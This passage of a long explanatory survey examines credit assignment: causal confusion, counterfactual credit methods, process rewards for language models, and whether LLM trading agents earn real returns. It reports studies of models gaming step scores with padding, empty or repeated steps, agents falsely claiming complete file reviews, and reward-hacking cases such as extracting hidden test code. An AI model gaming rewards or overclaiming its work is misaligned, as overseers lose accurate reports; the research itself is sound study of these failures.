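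A program can also go wrong by treating its own choice as a clue. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the right one. A model trained on the expert's games learns, correctly, that a prize follows whichever box the expert opens. Now the model has to play without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty:

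P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1

The true chance is a half, because choosing a box at random reveals nothing about its contents. In the notation of causal inference, do(·) marks an action that someone imposes from outside, so that it carries no information about its usual causes:

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion and distinguish it from confounded logs. The model predicts the expert's games perfectly, and the mistake arises only when the model chooses the actions. They show that a program can avoid the error by treating its own past actions as interventions and only the results as evidence, but the designer must know which variables influence which. The problem also disappears if the model has access to whatever the expert saw.

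Some systems choose actions that usually accompanied a high score. Ortega and colleagues warn that this can cause the same delusion. In the operator's log, 182 of the 252 outcomes fell on days when the operator acted. A program that tried to produce the outcome by copying what the operator did on days when it occurred would act 72% of the time, although the operator acted on only 20% of days.

### Separating skill from luck

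Researchers have developed several methods that credit an action only for what it changed. These methods are mainly meant to reduce noise, but they sound as if they might also stop an agent from taking credit for outcomes it predicted but did not cause.

Mesnard and colleagues give the example of Alice, who plays a poor game of soccer and wins because her teammate Megan is very good. Ordinary training would strengthen everything Alice did. Subtracting the average result does not help much, because before the game Alice had no idea how good Megan was. Their method, Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA), waits until the game is over and then subtracts the result that Alice could have expected with a teammate of Megan's ability. The step becomes

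(G − V(s, Φ)) × ∇ log π(a|s)

where G is the total later reward and Φ is information from after the action. The average step remains correct if Φ reveals nothing about which action the agent took, beyond what the situation already did. To enforce this, a second network tries to guess the action from Φ, and training penalizes Φ whenever the guess improves.

One test of CCA used a simulated building where an agent can pick up a key, then collect apples in a second room, and finally use the key to open a door. The door is worth one point. Each apple is worth either one or ten points, chosen at random for each attempt, which makes the key's effect on the total reward hard to detect. A standard method needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, whereas CCA quickly and consistently learned to open it. In a simpler test, however, CCA did worse when there was very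 little noise. Its hindsight information still contained traces of the action, so it attributed some of the agent's own success to luck.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, split the reward itself into parts. They use the advantage function, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a and V(s) is the expected reward before choosing. The advantage is their measure of skill. Luck, B, is the difference between how good the next situation turns out to be and how good it was expected to be after the action. Leaving out the discount that such methods usually apply to later rewards,

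total reward = V(start) + sum of A + sum of B

Pan and Schölkopf trained agents on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. Including the luck term, B, made no difference in games without randomness but improved results in the others. B is difficult to include because it must average zero over everything that could have happened next, which requires knowing the probability of each outcome. The researchers approximate these probabilities with a learned model, which adds computation and settings to tune.

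Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, replay the attempt in a simulator instead. They replace some of the agent's actions with fresh draws from its policy and see how much the reward falls. An action's credit, φ, is a weighted average of the difference it makes across all possible sets of replacements:

φ(t) = Σ w(Z) × [f(Z and t) − f(Z)]

Here f(Z) is the actual reward minus the reward when the simulator replaces the actions in set Z, and the sum covers every set that leaves out action t. The weights w come from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the gains of a cooperative game fairly among its players.

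Their SkillLuck test has 100 steps. The first action leads to either a skill branch, where the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, or a luck branch, where a coin flip determines it. While the agent still acts at random, both branches give an average reward of 0.5, so the advantage function gives the first action no credit. The new method gives the first action more credit when it leads to the skill branch, and gives no credit to the last action on the luck branch. Without added noise, several older methods learned the task as well or better. With noise of standard deviation 3, the new method beat all of them, and two standard methods, REINFORCE and PPO, failed. In another test, where only the first of 100 actions mattered, the new method succeeded in every run, REINFORCE in about 58% of runs, and PPO in about 5%.

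Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that can return to earlier states, and that they have not yet tried it on Atari games. The method also struggled with long combination locks, because replacing a few actions at random nearly always breaks the sequence. It has another weakness with exogenous outcomes, because the simulator reuses the recorded chance events only while the replay matches the original situation and action, and otherwise draws new ones. If it replayed a wet morning with the rain machine off, the new morning could be dry, even though the machine doesn't affect rain.

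None of these methods would stop the rain machine from earning false credit, because they all measure an action's effect on the reward. Consider a cloudy morning with a 60% chance of rain, when the program runs the machine half the time. It runs the machine, and rain falls. After the fuel charge of 0.2 points, it earns 0.8 points whether the rule pays for all rain or only for rain after a run. Pan and Schölkopf's formula divides those 0.8 points as follows:

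| What the rule pays for | Average | Skill | Luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain after a run | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | 0.8 |
| All rain | 0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0.8 |

When an agent is rewarded for rain only if it ran the machine first, running the machine counts as skill. This is correct about the reward, because the run caused the agent to receive it, but the run did not cause the rain.

The skill column is also a poor guide for an auditor, because it compares an action with what the agent usually does. If the program always ran the machine on cloudy mornings, the average would rise to 0.4 and the skill would fall to zero under the first rule, even though the program would still have to run the machine to earn any points. Li and colleagues' method has the same property when it draws replacement actions from the agent's own policy, as it does in training. An auditor would want to compare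 the action with doing nothing, and to measure rain instead of points.

### What more training can fix

Noise is the easiest problem to fix with more data. An agent that earns $1 for every outcome may act on A days early in training because it happened to have a good week, but further training eventually corrects this because the average update is in the right direction. This can still take an impractical amount of data. In one of Mesnard and colleagues' tests, a mix of several tasks, the standard method had not learned the harder tasks after two billion steps, while CCA learned them all in under 500 million.

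Adding more logs from the same operator does not remove the confounding. Trying the policy is more informative, because the program predicts outcomes on 91% of days and they occur on 28.8%. But to measure what its actions add, the program must also take no action on some days.

If the agent is rewarded for credited outcomes, more training increases the false credit. At the start, the agent acts on half of all days, gets credit for 144 outcomes and causes 19. Once fully trained, with each action costing 10 cents, it acts on every A and B day, gets credit for 252 outcomes and causes 32. The excess credit rises from 125 to 220. Training does stop the agent from wasting money on C days. But if each outcome is worth $1 to the client, the result after costs is $242, compared with $250 if the agent had never acted and $260 if it had learned from a reward for every outcome.

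Better credit assignment would not prevent an agent from learning to take credit for outcomes it did not cause, and could make it learn this faster. Li and colleagues prove that training on the credits they assign leads to the same best policy as training on the original reward, which is what a developer wants if the reward is right. If the original reward is given for outcomes credited to the agent, the best policy is to collect those outcomes. The same concern applies to language models that are rewarded for individual reasoning steps. Changing what the agent learns to pursue requires changing the reward, for example to a difference reward, which subtracts what the outcome would have been without the agent's action.

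## Are language models rewarded for steps that did not help?

They can be, depending on what the reward measures. A language model solving a maths problem usually writes out its reasoning in steps. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so every step gets the same credit or blame. A process reward scores each step separately. These scores usually come from a second model, called a process reward model, because paying people to grade every step is too expensive.

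Some process reward models score each step on whether it is correct. Others estimate the chance that the final answer will be right, given the work so far, so a step can get a high score simply because success was already likely.

### Promise and progress

Suppose a model takes two steps on an easy problem and two on a hard one. A step's promise is the model's chance of eventually solving the problem after taking it, and its progress is how much the step changed that chance.

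| Step | Chance before | Chance after (promise) | Change (progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, step 1: restates the question | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Easy problem, step 2: solves the equation | 80% | 95% | +15 points |
| Hard problem, step 1: finds the right method | 10% | 50% | +40 points |
| Hard problem, step 2: makes a clumsy substitution | 50% | 45% | −5 points |

A reward equal to the promise gives 0.80 for restating the question and only 0.50 for finding the right method. It even gives 0.45 for the substitution, which made success less likely. The promise is the chance of success before the step plus the change, much as credit on the A days was the baseline plus the effect. A reward equal to the progress (the advantage function of the last section) includes only the change. The chance before the step is the chance of success if the model carries on as usual. It is not quite a baseline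 probability, because a model that stops writing never gives an answer.

On the easy problem, the promise rewards total 1.75, and restating the question again would add 0.80. The progress rewards total 0.15 no matter how many times the model restates the question, because the changes always sum to the last chance minus the first.

If training compared every possible next step from the same position, both rewards would favour the same step, since the starting chance of success would be the same. The choice of reward matters when a program compares steps from different positions. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, give an example from beam search, in which a program extends several partial solutions and keeps only the best few. One step lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points from a strong position, while another raises it by 20 points from a weak one.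 A program that ranks steps by promise, the chance of success after the step, keeps the first and may drop the second, even if the weaker solution had more room to improve.

Setlur and colleagues therefore added a reward for progress to the usual reward for success. They measured progress by how much each step helped a different model, the "prover", to finish the problem, because ordinary training already takes the model's own progress into account. The prover can't be very strong or very weak, since it would then succeed or fail after almost any step and could not be used to tell which steps helped.

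One way to get a stronger prover is to give the same model several attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability Q, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − Q)^K

A step that raises the chance of success in a single attempt from 5% to 10% raises the chance of at least one success in four attempts from about 19% to 34%, which makes the progress easier to detect. But with 32 attempts, a step that raises the single-attempt chance from 50% to 70% shows almost no progress, because the prover would nearly always succeed at least once without the step. In a search test with a small Gemma model, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

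On a set of competition maths problems, searching with progress scores was over 8% more accurate than generating complete answers and picking one with an outcome scorer. In reinforcement learning, adding the progress reward raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone, and matched their accuracy with about a sixth as many samples. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded promise under the prover instead, the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A better solution would have received a higher reward, but training got stuck before the model found one. The model tries only a few of the possible steps during training, and a positive score reinforces whichever one it happened to write.

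Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, apply the distinction to agents that shop on a simulated website or play simple games. Single actions in these tasks are hard to call right or wrong. To post a comment, for example, an agent may first have to leave the page and log in. AgentPRM trains its scorer to get both quantities right:

loss = ½ × (error in promise)² + β × (error in progress)²

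where β sets the weight of the second term. With a three-billion-parameter model and the widest search, AgentPRM scored 76.0 on the shopping task, compared with 54.5 for a scorer that considered only promise. On one of the games the two were nearly equal, at 89.8 and 89.1.

AgentPRM still estimates promise. The second term makes the differences between successive estimates more accurate, but an action that does nothing would still get a high score if the agent took it from a strong position.

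### Models that exploit step scores

If a developer adds up step scores, a model can earn more by writing more steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a method called PURE, which discourages this by using the lowest step score instead of the sum. A model can also raise an average score by adding steps. If one step in four is wrong, the average correctness is 75%, but splitting one of the correct steps into five raises it to 87.5%. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models split steps this way when average step correctness made up 40% of the reward, and that this reward gave the worst accuracy of those tested.

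Models can also pad their work with correct but useless material. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes models writing accurate sentences that added no information, and introduces a penalty for sentences that closely resemble earlier ones. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques began repeating itself, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

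Training a language model on step scores alone can raise its scores while its accuracy stays low. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. With one of the two scorers they used, which estimated the chance of success, the model's average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 4%. Rewording the solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in score on new problems, so the scorer was partly rewarding style.

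The other scorer looked for mistakes and judged each solution by its weakest step. The model learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which earned a perfect score because it contains no mistakes. Using the lowest step score removes the incentive to pad an answer, but a model can still gain by avoiding any statement that could be wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a similar collapse into empty replies.

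The AIME problems may have been too hard for such a small model, so its low accuracy is weak evidence that step scores harmed it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives a clearer case. Its model began with about 53% accuracy on the test problems. Training it on step scores, without information about which final answers were right, reduced its accuracy to 2.2% or less within 40 training steps with all three scorers.

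These collapses differ from earning credit on A days because the replies were not going to lead to right answers. The scorers were wrong, and an accurate estimate of the chance of success would have given the replies almost no reward. Better scorers would fix this problem, but even a perfectly accurate promise score would reward an empty step, such as rephrasing the problem, whenever success was likely.

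Developers can also keep the outcome reward and add step scores. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, did this with a model that edits film trailers. One model scored each turn, and another helped score the final edit. With a fixed weight on the step scores, those scores kept rising after the outcome scores began to fall. The editing model learned to keep inspecting footage and calling tools, and often never finished. Reducing the weight to zero partway through training gave the best overall result.

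| Reward | Overall score | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Outcome plus step scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Outcome plus step scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

Most of the improvement came on the longest type of task, where even the fixed weight beat outcome rewards alone. Step scores can therefore help a model early on, when it rarely succeeds and so learns little from outcomes, but they can become harmful once it has learned how to collect them.

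Another option is to use some step scores only as penalties. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that a coding agent could rerun the same test command several times to convince a judge that it had repeatedly tried to fix a bug. Its training method subtracts a point for such repetition but never adds one for avoiding it, so the agent can't gain reward from the extra check.

### Lessons drawn from luck

Agents can also learn without further training by writing notes after one run and reading them before the next. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether chance outcomes lead agents to write bad advice in these notes.

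The experiment used 256 invented worlds, each with a routine task, such as exporting sales records, and two tools that could do it. In a log, one tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its recent runs and the other in 50–70%. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run, choosing both the tool and the result, and a language model wrote a lesson about it. The model followed instructions from ReasoningBank, an agent memory system with one set of instructions for successes and another for failures. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the previous result and one note, and picked a tool for the next run. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers.

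| Previous run | Chose the worse tool, with the lesson | Chose the worse tool, with an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Nakayashiki isolated the lesson's contribution by measuring the effect of the previous result when the model had the lesson, then subtracting the effect when it had the irrelevant note. For the better tool, the difference is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points. For the worse tool, where the misleading result is a success, it is (0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 points. Bad luck therefore produced misleading lessons much more often than good luck did.

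The lesson gave the model no new evidence, because the model could already see the log and the previous result. One more failure would not have made the better tool worse than the other in any of the worlds. However, some of the switches may have been reasonable caution about a tool that could still be broken. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent, compared with 18.1 in the other half.

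Results also varied widely between models. After the better tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse one 39.1% of the time with the lesson, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

ReasoningBank's instructions may explain why failures had more influence than successes. After a failure, the writer has to work out what went wrong and how to prevent it, which assumes that something about the run was at fault. After a lucky success, the log still contains evidence against the worse tool. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation directly, but changing the instructions helped. Asking the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, with an option to recommend no change, reduced it to 3.1%.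 Neither change helped every model, and Nakayashiki did not check whether either change would stop an agent from noticing that a tool had really broken.

The agent misattributed a chance failure to a good choice and then performed worse. This was not opportunistic timing, because the agent could not foresee the failure, could not choose when to act, and earned nothing by switching tools.

Misattribution could still lead to opportunistic timing if an agent recorded in its notes that its actions had caused successes that would have happened anyway. Lucky successes had only a tiny effect in the study, which is reassuring, but every agent could check its lesson against a long record of both tools. An agent without such a record might be easier to mislead.

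### Claiming work that was not done

An agent can also get credit by saying it did something it did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do this when reviewing a collection of files. The researchers gave twelve models five tasks, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs, and ran each task 20 times per model. One model refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. All the files in a task fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

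The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, the agents still failed to cover every file in 67.9% of runs. A judge model then compared each incomplete review with the agent's report:

- 52.8% of these reports falsely claimed a complete review.
- 27.5% did not mention the gap.
- 19.6% admitted it.

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together, these groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Requiring six of the models to delegate work to other agents increased the number of complete reviews, but 83–100% of each model's incomplete reviews were still misleading.

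The false claims also hid defects the agents had missed. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted gaps missed 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

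One possible cause is training that rewards a convincing report when the grader can't see the work behind it. Smyth and colleagues did not test this, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. A grader can catch these claims by comparing the report with the agent's log. But that check would not expose an agent that takes credit for a real outcome it didn't cause, such as a smooth software release that would have gone equally well without the agent's review.

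### The missing test

A keyword search of preprints from 2025 onward found no direct test of whether a language-model agent times its actions to get credit for an event it can forecast. One search could easily miss such a study, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a recent overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not mention one either. It collects many cases of models getting high scores in ways their developers did not intend, including agents looking up known solutions, extracting hidden test code and breaking into other organizations' computers to find answers. None of the cases involves an agent waiting for a good outcome that was already going to happen.

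Most coding tests give an agent little opportunity to take credit for a success it did not cause, because a bug stays in the program until someone fixes it, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. Testing for this behavior would require problems that often resolve themselves. Researchers could put an agent in charge of a simulated website whose outages usually end without help, and give it a status page that predicts when they will end. They could reward some agents for every recovery that follows a restart and others for total time online. If the first group restarted the site mainly when it was about to recover anyway, and the second group did not, that would be direct evidence that the first group timed its restarts to take credit for those recoveries.

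## Do AI trading agents earn the returns they are credited with?

There may be no direct tests of opportunistic timing in language models, but researchers have closely studied trading agents, which are programs that decide what to buy and when. They give a language model prices and news, prompt it for orders, and send the orders to a broker or simulator.

Trading is a clear example because a small trader does not move the market. Suppose a program buys $1,000 of a large company's shares and the price rises 10%. The price would have risen anyway, but the account shows a $100 profit and a leaderboard credits it to the program. An investor can also check the alternative, as Hatfield's clients could not, by looking up what a different portfolio would have earned over the same days.

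This advantage disappears when many agents trade together in a small market. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which thousands of agents traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies with their users' real money. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour, which could have raised the price by itself.

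### Foresight, exposure and look-ahead

A trading agent makes an investor money if it predicts a rise in a share price and buys first, whereas a rainmaker who only predicts rain does nothing to help a farmer get it. The agent did not cause the rise, but it did cause the investor to own the shares. Its contribution is the difference between what the account earned and what the money would have earned without the agent.

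An account can also grow without any foresight, simply because it holds shares while the market rises. Finance separates this exposure from skill with a regression, which in its simplest form is

agent's return − cash return = α + β × (market return − cash return) + noise

Beta (β) measures how strongly the account moves with the market, and alpha (α) is the average return left over after accounting for that movement. Suppose that in one year stocks return 12% and cash returns 4%. An agent that keeps 60% of the account in an index fund and 40% in cash earns 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8%. This is the return expected from an account with a beta of 0.6, so the agent's alpha is zero. If the investor had agreed to pay a fifth of the profit on $100,000, the fee would be $1,760, even though anyone could set up the same mix in a few minutes.

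Researchers usually include other exposures, called styles or factors, such as a preference for small companies or recent winners. Alpha then measures what the agent adds for an investor who could have bought the same exposures cheaply. Someone who would otherwise have held cash may gain a lot from an agent with no alpha, but an index fund would have produced the same gain.

In a test on past data, called a backtest, an agent can also profit from look-ahead, which is information that nobody had at the time of the decision. The test may give the agent a headline before it was published, or the model may have learned from its training data what happened next. Either way, the forecast is accurate, but the agent won't have that information when it trades live.

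### Ninety-one runs in three markets

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six small and mid-sized models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta on trading the stocks of 56 large US companies. Each agent started with $100,000, placed orders after every fifth day's close, and traded at the next opening price. It could hold up to ten stocks and paid trading costs, but could not borrow or bet on falling prices. In 48 of the 91 runs, Wang hid the companies' names and the dates. The results of those runs are below, with SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, for comparison.

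| Period | SPY | Average return of each model | Average share of money in stocks | Simple trend-following rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2026, a rise | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | 57% | +19.0% |
| 2022, a slow fall | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | 44% | −5.9% |
| 2020, a crash and rebound | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | 49% | +67.4% |

All six models beat SPY in 2022 by keeping more than half of their money out of stocks, and a leaderboard for that year would have made them look skilled. But their timing in 2020 was poor. On average, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the February peak, 14% at the March low, and only 42% at the end of June, when most of the rebound was over.

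Wang then estimated each run's exposure to the market, company size, growth stocks and recent winners. In the median run, these exposures made up 78% of the total when the return's components were added up by absolute size. No run had a statistically significant alpha, the part of the return that the exposures don't explain. The largest t-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) was 1.79 in absolute value, below the usual threshold of about 2.

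That result alone is weak evidence against skill. A single run's alpha typically had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year, so even an agent with a true alpha of 10% would usually have failed the test. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so as a group these agents probably added nothing and may have lost money through their choices.

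Wang also scored 9,101 individual purchases and sales. For each one, a program swapped in a random stock from the same sector 1,000 times, keeping the day and direction of the trade. Without skill, a run's average decision would rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions. The agents' runs averaged the 54th. If the runs were independent, that average would have a standard error of about three points, so luck could easily explain the difference. The stocks the agents sold went on to beat SPY by 0.32% over the next five days, so the sales did slightly more harm than good.

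This comparison keeps the day and sector fixed, so it cannot detect skill at choosing either. Wang therefore also kept each portfolio's daily weights and replaced the holdings with random stocks from any sector. The agents' returns ranked at the 55th percentile, so the agents may have a little skill at choosing sectors.

All five models that traded regularly preferred stocks with good headlines. But a stock's news score had a correlation of only 0.004 with its return relative to SPY over the following week. In a further test, two of the models earned about as much without headlines.

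In another experiment, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep half of its money in cash. Its return was 24.3 percentage points higher in 2022 than without the instruction, and 24.8 points lower in 2020. The returns from its choice of stocks barely changed. A developer who tested the prompt only on 2022 could have mistaken lower market exposure for a better agent.

### Beating the index without picking good stocks

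An agent can beat the index and still pick stocks badly. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from ten companies on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese stocks, from January 2024 to April 2026. The agents saw only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, with names and dates hidden. Five of the ten beat the index, which rose 36.9%.

The researchers divided each agent's return into a part common to all the stocks, a part due to nine styles, and a remainder due to the selection of individual stocks. Four of the agents show the range, in percentage points averaged over repeated runs:

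| Model | Common | Style | Selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0 | 16.6 | +0.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 36.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

Nine of the ten agents had negative selection alpha, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, had selection alpha barely above zero. All ten gained from style, including the one that lost money overall.

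This split may be too strict. The nine styles include momentum, volatility and the relation between price and volume. The agents had only prices and volumes to work with, so much of what a skilled agent could have learned from them would count as style. An investor who would otherwise have held the index also did better with Qwen3.6-Plus, whatever the source of the gain. But the styles that paid in these two years may not pay in the next two. An overly strict split also doesn't easily explain the large negative selection figures, because those agents did much worse than their own exposures would have.

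### Headlines that arrive too early

Wang used a simple rule to measure how much profit a small timing error can create. The rule buys a stock for a day after a headline reports better-than-expected results or a higher forecast, and bets against the stock after bad results or a lower forecast. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date. A headline from 16:05 then appears next to that day's closing price, which the market set at 16:00, so the program can trade at a price from before the news.

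With headlines matched by date, the rule earned an average of 32.0 basis points per trade on the 2026 data (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). When Wang withheld each headline until its publication time and traded at the next opening price, the same rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close, which earned 103.0 basis points per trade when matched by date but lost 8.3 when matched by publication time. If each of those headlines produced one trade, the other 266 trades in the first test lost about 15 basis points each, so all of that test's profit came from trading on headlines before they were published.

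Seeing the news early did not help the language models in the same way. Wang gave two of them the evening's headlines before they decided but made them trade at the next morning's price, and their returns did not measurably improve. By then the price already reflected the news, so early headlines help most when the simulator also lets a model trade at a price from before the news.

The choice of stocks can also leak information about the future. Wang's 56 companies are among the largest today, but nobody had that list in January 2020. An equal investment in all of them would have earned 40.1% that year, more than twice SPY's return. In their survey *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) counted 80 studies that tested complete trading agents. Only 48 reported any control for this problem, and 50 reported keeping their training and test periods in chronological order.

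Developers can test for some leaks directly. Wang's program replays an agent's recorded orders in a market where every price and headline after a chosen test day is random. If this changes anything the agent saw up to that day, information from the future must have reached it. Wang planted 48 leaks to see whether the program would catch them. With test days at fixed points in each period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs because the agents made no decisions on the test days. It caught all 48 leaks when Wang moved the test days to the agents' decision days.

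### Memory as a leaked forecast

That check cannot detect what a model learned in training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, and the 95% interval included zero. Therefore, in a backtest on 2022, the model starts with something close to the forecasts in the bottom rows of the 1,000-day example.

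Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Profit Mirage* that much of the success of published trading agents comes from the underlying models having memorized market outcomes. They tested five agents built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, over one period in 2021 and another in late 2024. The market rose by about 13% to 14% in each period, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later one. FinMem's returns fell the most. Its developers had reported superior trading performance in *FinMem* (2023) and attributed it to the design of the agent's memory. When Li, Zeng and colleagues altered the news and prices that the agents saw, 82% of FinMem's predictions stayed the same, as one would expect if it was recalling the outcomes.

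The comparison covers only one period on each side of the cutoff, and similar market returns do not make two periods equally easy to trade. The agents also still made a profit after the fall of 50% to 72%. *Profit Mirage* is therefore good evidence that old backtests are unreliable, but it cannot show how much of each agent's profit came from memory.

An agent that remembers past market outcomes does not necessarily use them when it trades. In Wang's 91 runs, agents that saw real stock names earned only 1.3 percentage points more than matching agents that did not, mostly because they held more stock. Naming the stocks did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts, even though it remembered 2022 well.

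A second study by the same researcher, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), found stronger signs that an agent had used its memory. It tested five models before 598 company earnings announcements. Buying before every announcement earned an average of 18.1 basis points after costs, nearly all of it from 2020. The agents mostly bought too, and none did significantly better than buying every time. The results were similar after 409 sharp price falls on bad news. One agent bought 96% of the falling stocks, and no agent's choices beat buying all of them.

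An agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception. Before its training cutoff, it earned 32.6 basis points per announcement when it saw the company's name and 1.4 when it did not. After the cutoff, it lost 25.5 basis points per announcement when it saw the name.

Memory is a natural explanation for the reversal, but a habit of buying familiar companies could produce a similar one. The announcements before this model's cutoff all came from 2020 and 2022, when buying after every announcement earned about 38 basis points on average. The later ones all came from 2026, when the same strategy lost an average of 32.6 basis points. The agent's results followed the same pattern. However, its early gains were much steadier than the strategy's, with a t-statistic of 3.71 compared with 2.21 in the strategy's best year, which supports the memory explanation.

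Wang also gave GPT-5.6 Luna only the stock symbol and the dates. It correctly predicted the direction of the price for 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff, which is clearly better than guessing, and for 53.3% afterwards. The drop is less certain, because there were only 137 later announcements and the difference of 5.9 points has a standard error of almost 5. The title's claim that memory was the only edge is a little too strong for the bad-news test, where the advantage of seeing names did not shrink after the cutoff.

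### Evidence of real skill

Language models can extract some information about future prices from news. Wang cites Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found that ChatGPT's scores for headlines predicted returns over the following days, with a stronger effect for small companies. In the 91-run study, GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of headlines also had a small but significant correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns, even with correct publication times. But the top-ranked stocks changed so often that a charge of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have erased the gain.

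*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) reports a stronger signal with company names hidden. In data from 2025, a risk-assessment agent's scores had a correlation of 0.0515 with returns over the next 21 days. That could be useful to someone trading many stocks, but the agent's inputs included each stock's beta and volatility, so its scores may partly reflect an investment style that happened to be profitable that year. The agent's correlation over the full test was only 0.011, and those of two other agents were close to zero.

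Live trading removes the risk of look-ahead because the agents cannot have seen prices that do not exist yet. *AlphaCrafter* (2026) describes a team of agents that traded at live prices with simulated money, after the training cutoffs of all the models involved. Its results were stable across models and repeated trials. That is encouraging, but stable exposure could also produce stable results. Only a comparison with a portfolio of matching exposure would show whether the agents chose well.

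The largest live record is less favourable. Besides the cryptocurrency contest, where 16.2% of accounts finished with a profit, Barton and colleagues followed several hundred agents from June to August 2026. Most traded with simulated money at live prices. Over one week late in the study, 15% of the agents made a profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Together, the agents would have lost about $148,000 by late July even without fees.

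However, the agents' results are not directly comparable with the human traders', because the agents had about four times as much exposure relative to the size of their accounts and bet on rising prices more often. A bad week for the market would therefore have hurt the agents more. The human sample also came from a leaderboard, which may have favoured successful traders.

More capable models might do better, and so might agents with private data or faster access to news. Wang's main study gave each agent one general prompt and no tools, and three of its six models had only one run for each period and condition. It also covered only very large companies, whose prices absorb news quickly. But Zhu and colleagues' test included larger models with tools for researching stocks, and Barton and colleagues found no measurable difference in decision quality when they gave several leading models the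 same 416 recorded situations.

A modest alpha would be very hard to detect in a live account. If the standard error is 7.2 percentage points after one year, an agent that truly added 2% a year would need about 52 years of trading to reach a t-statistic of 2. Scoring thousands of separate decisions against random choices can give an answer sooner, as long as the decisions don't all depend on the same few market moves.

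## How often do advertising and notification systems claim what would have happened anyway?

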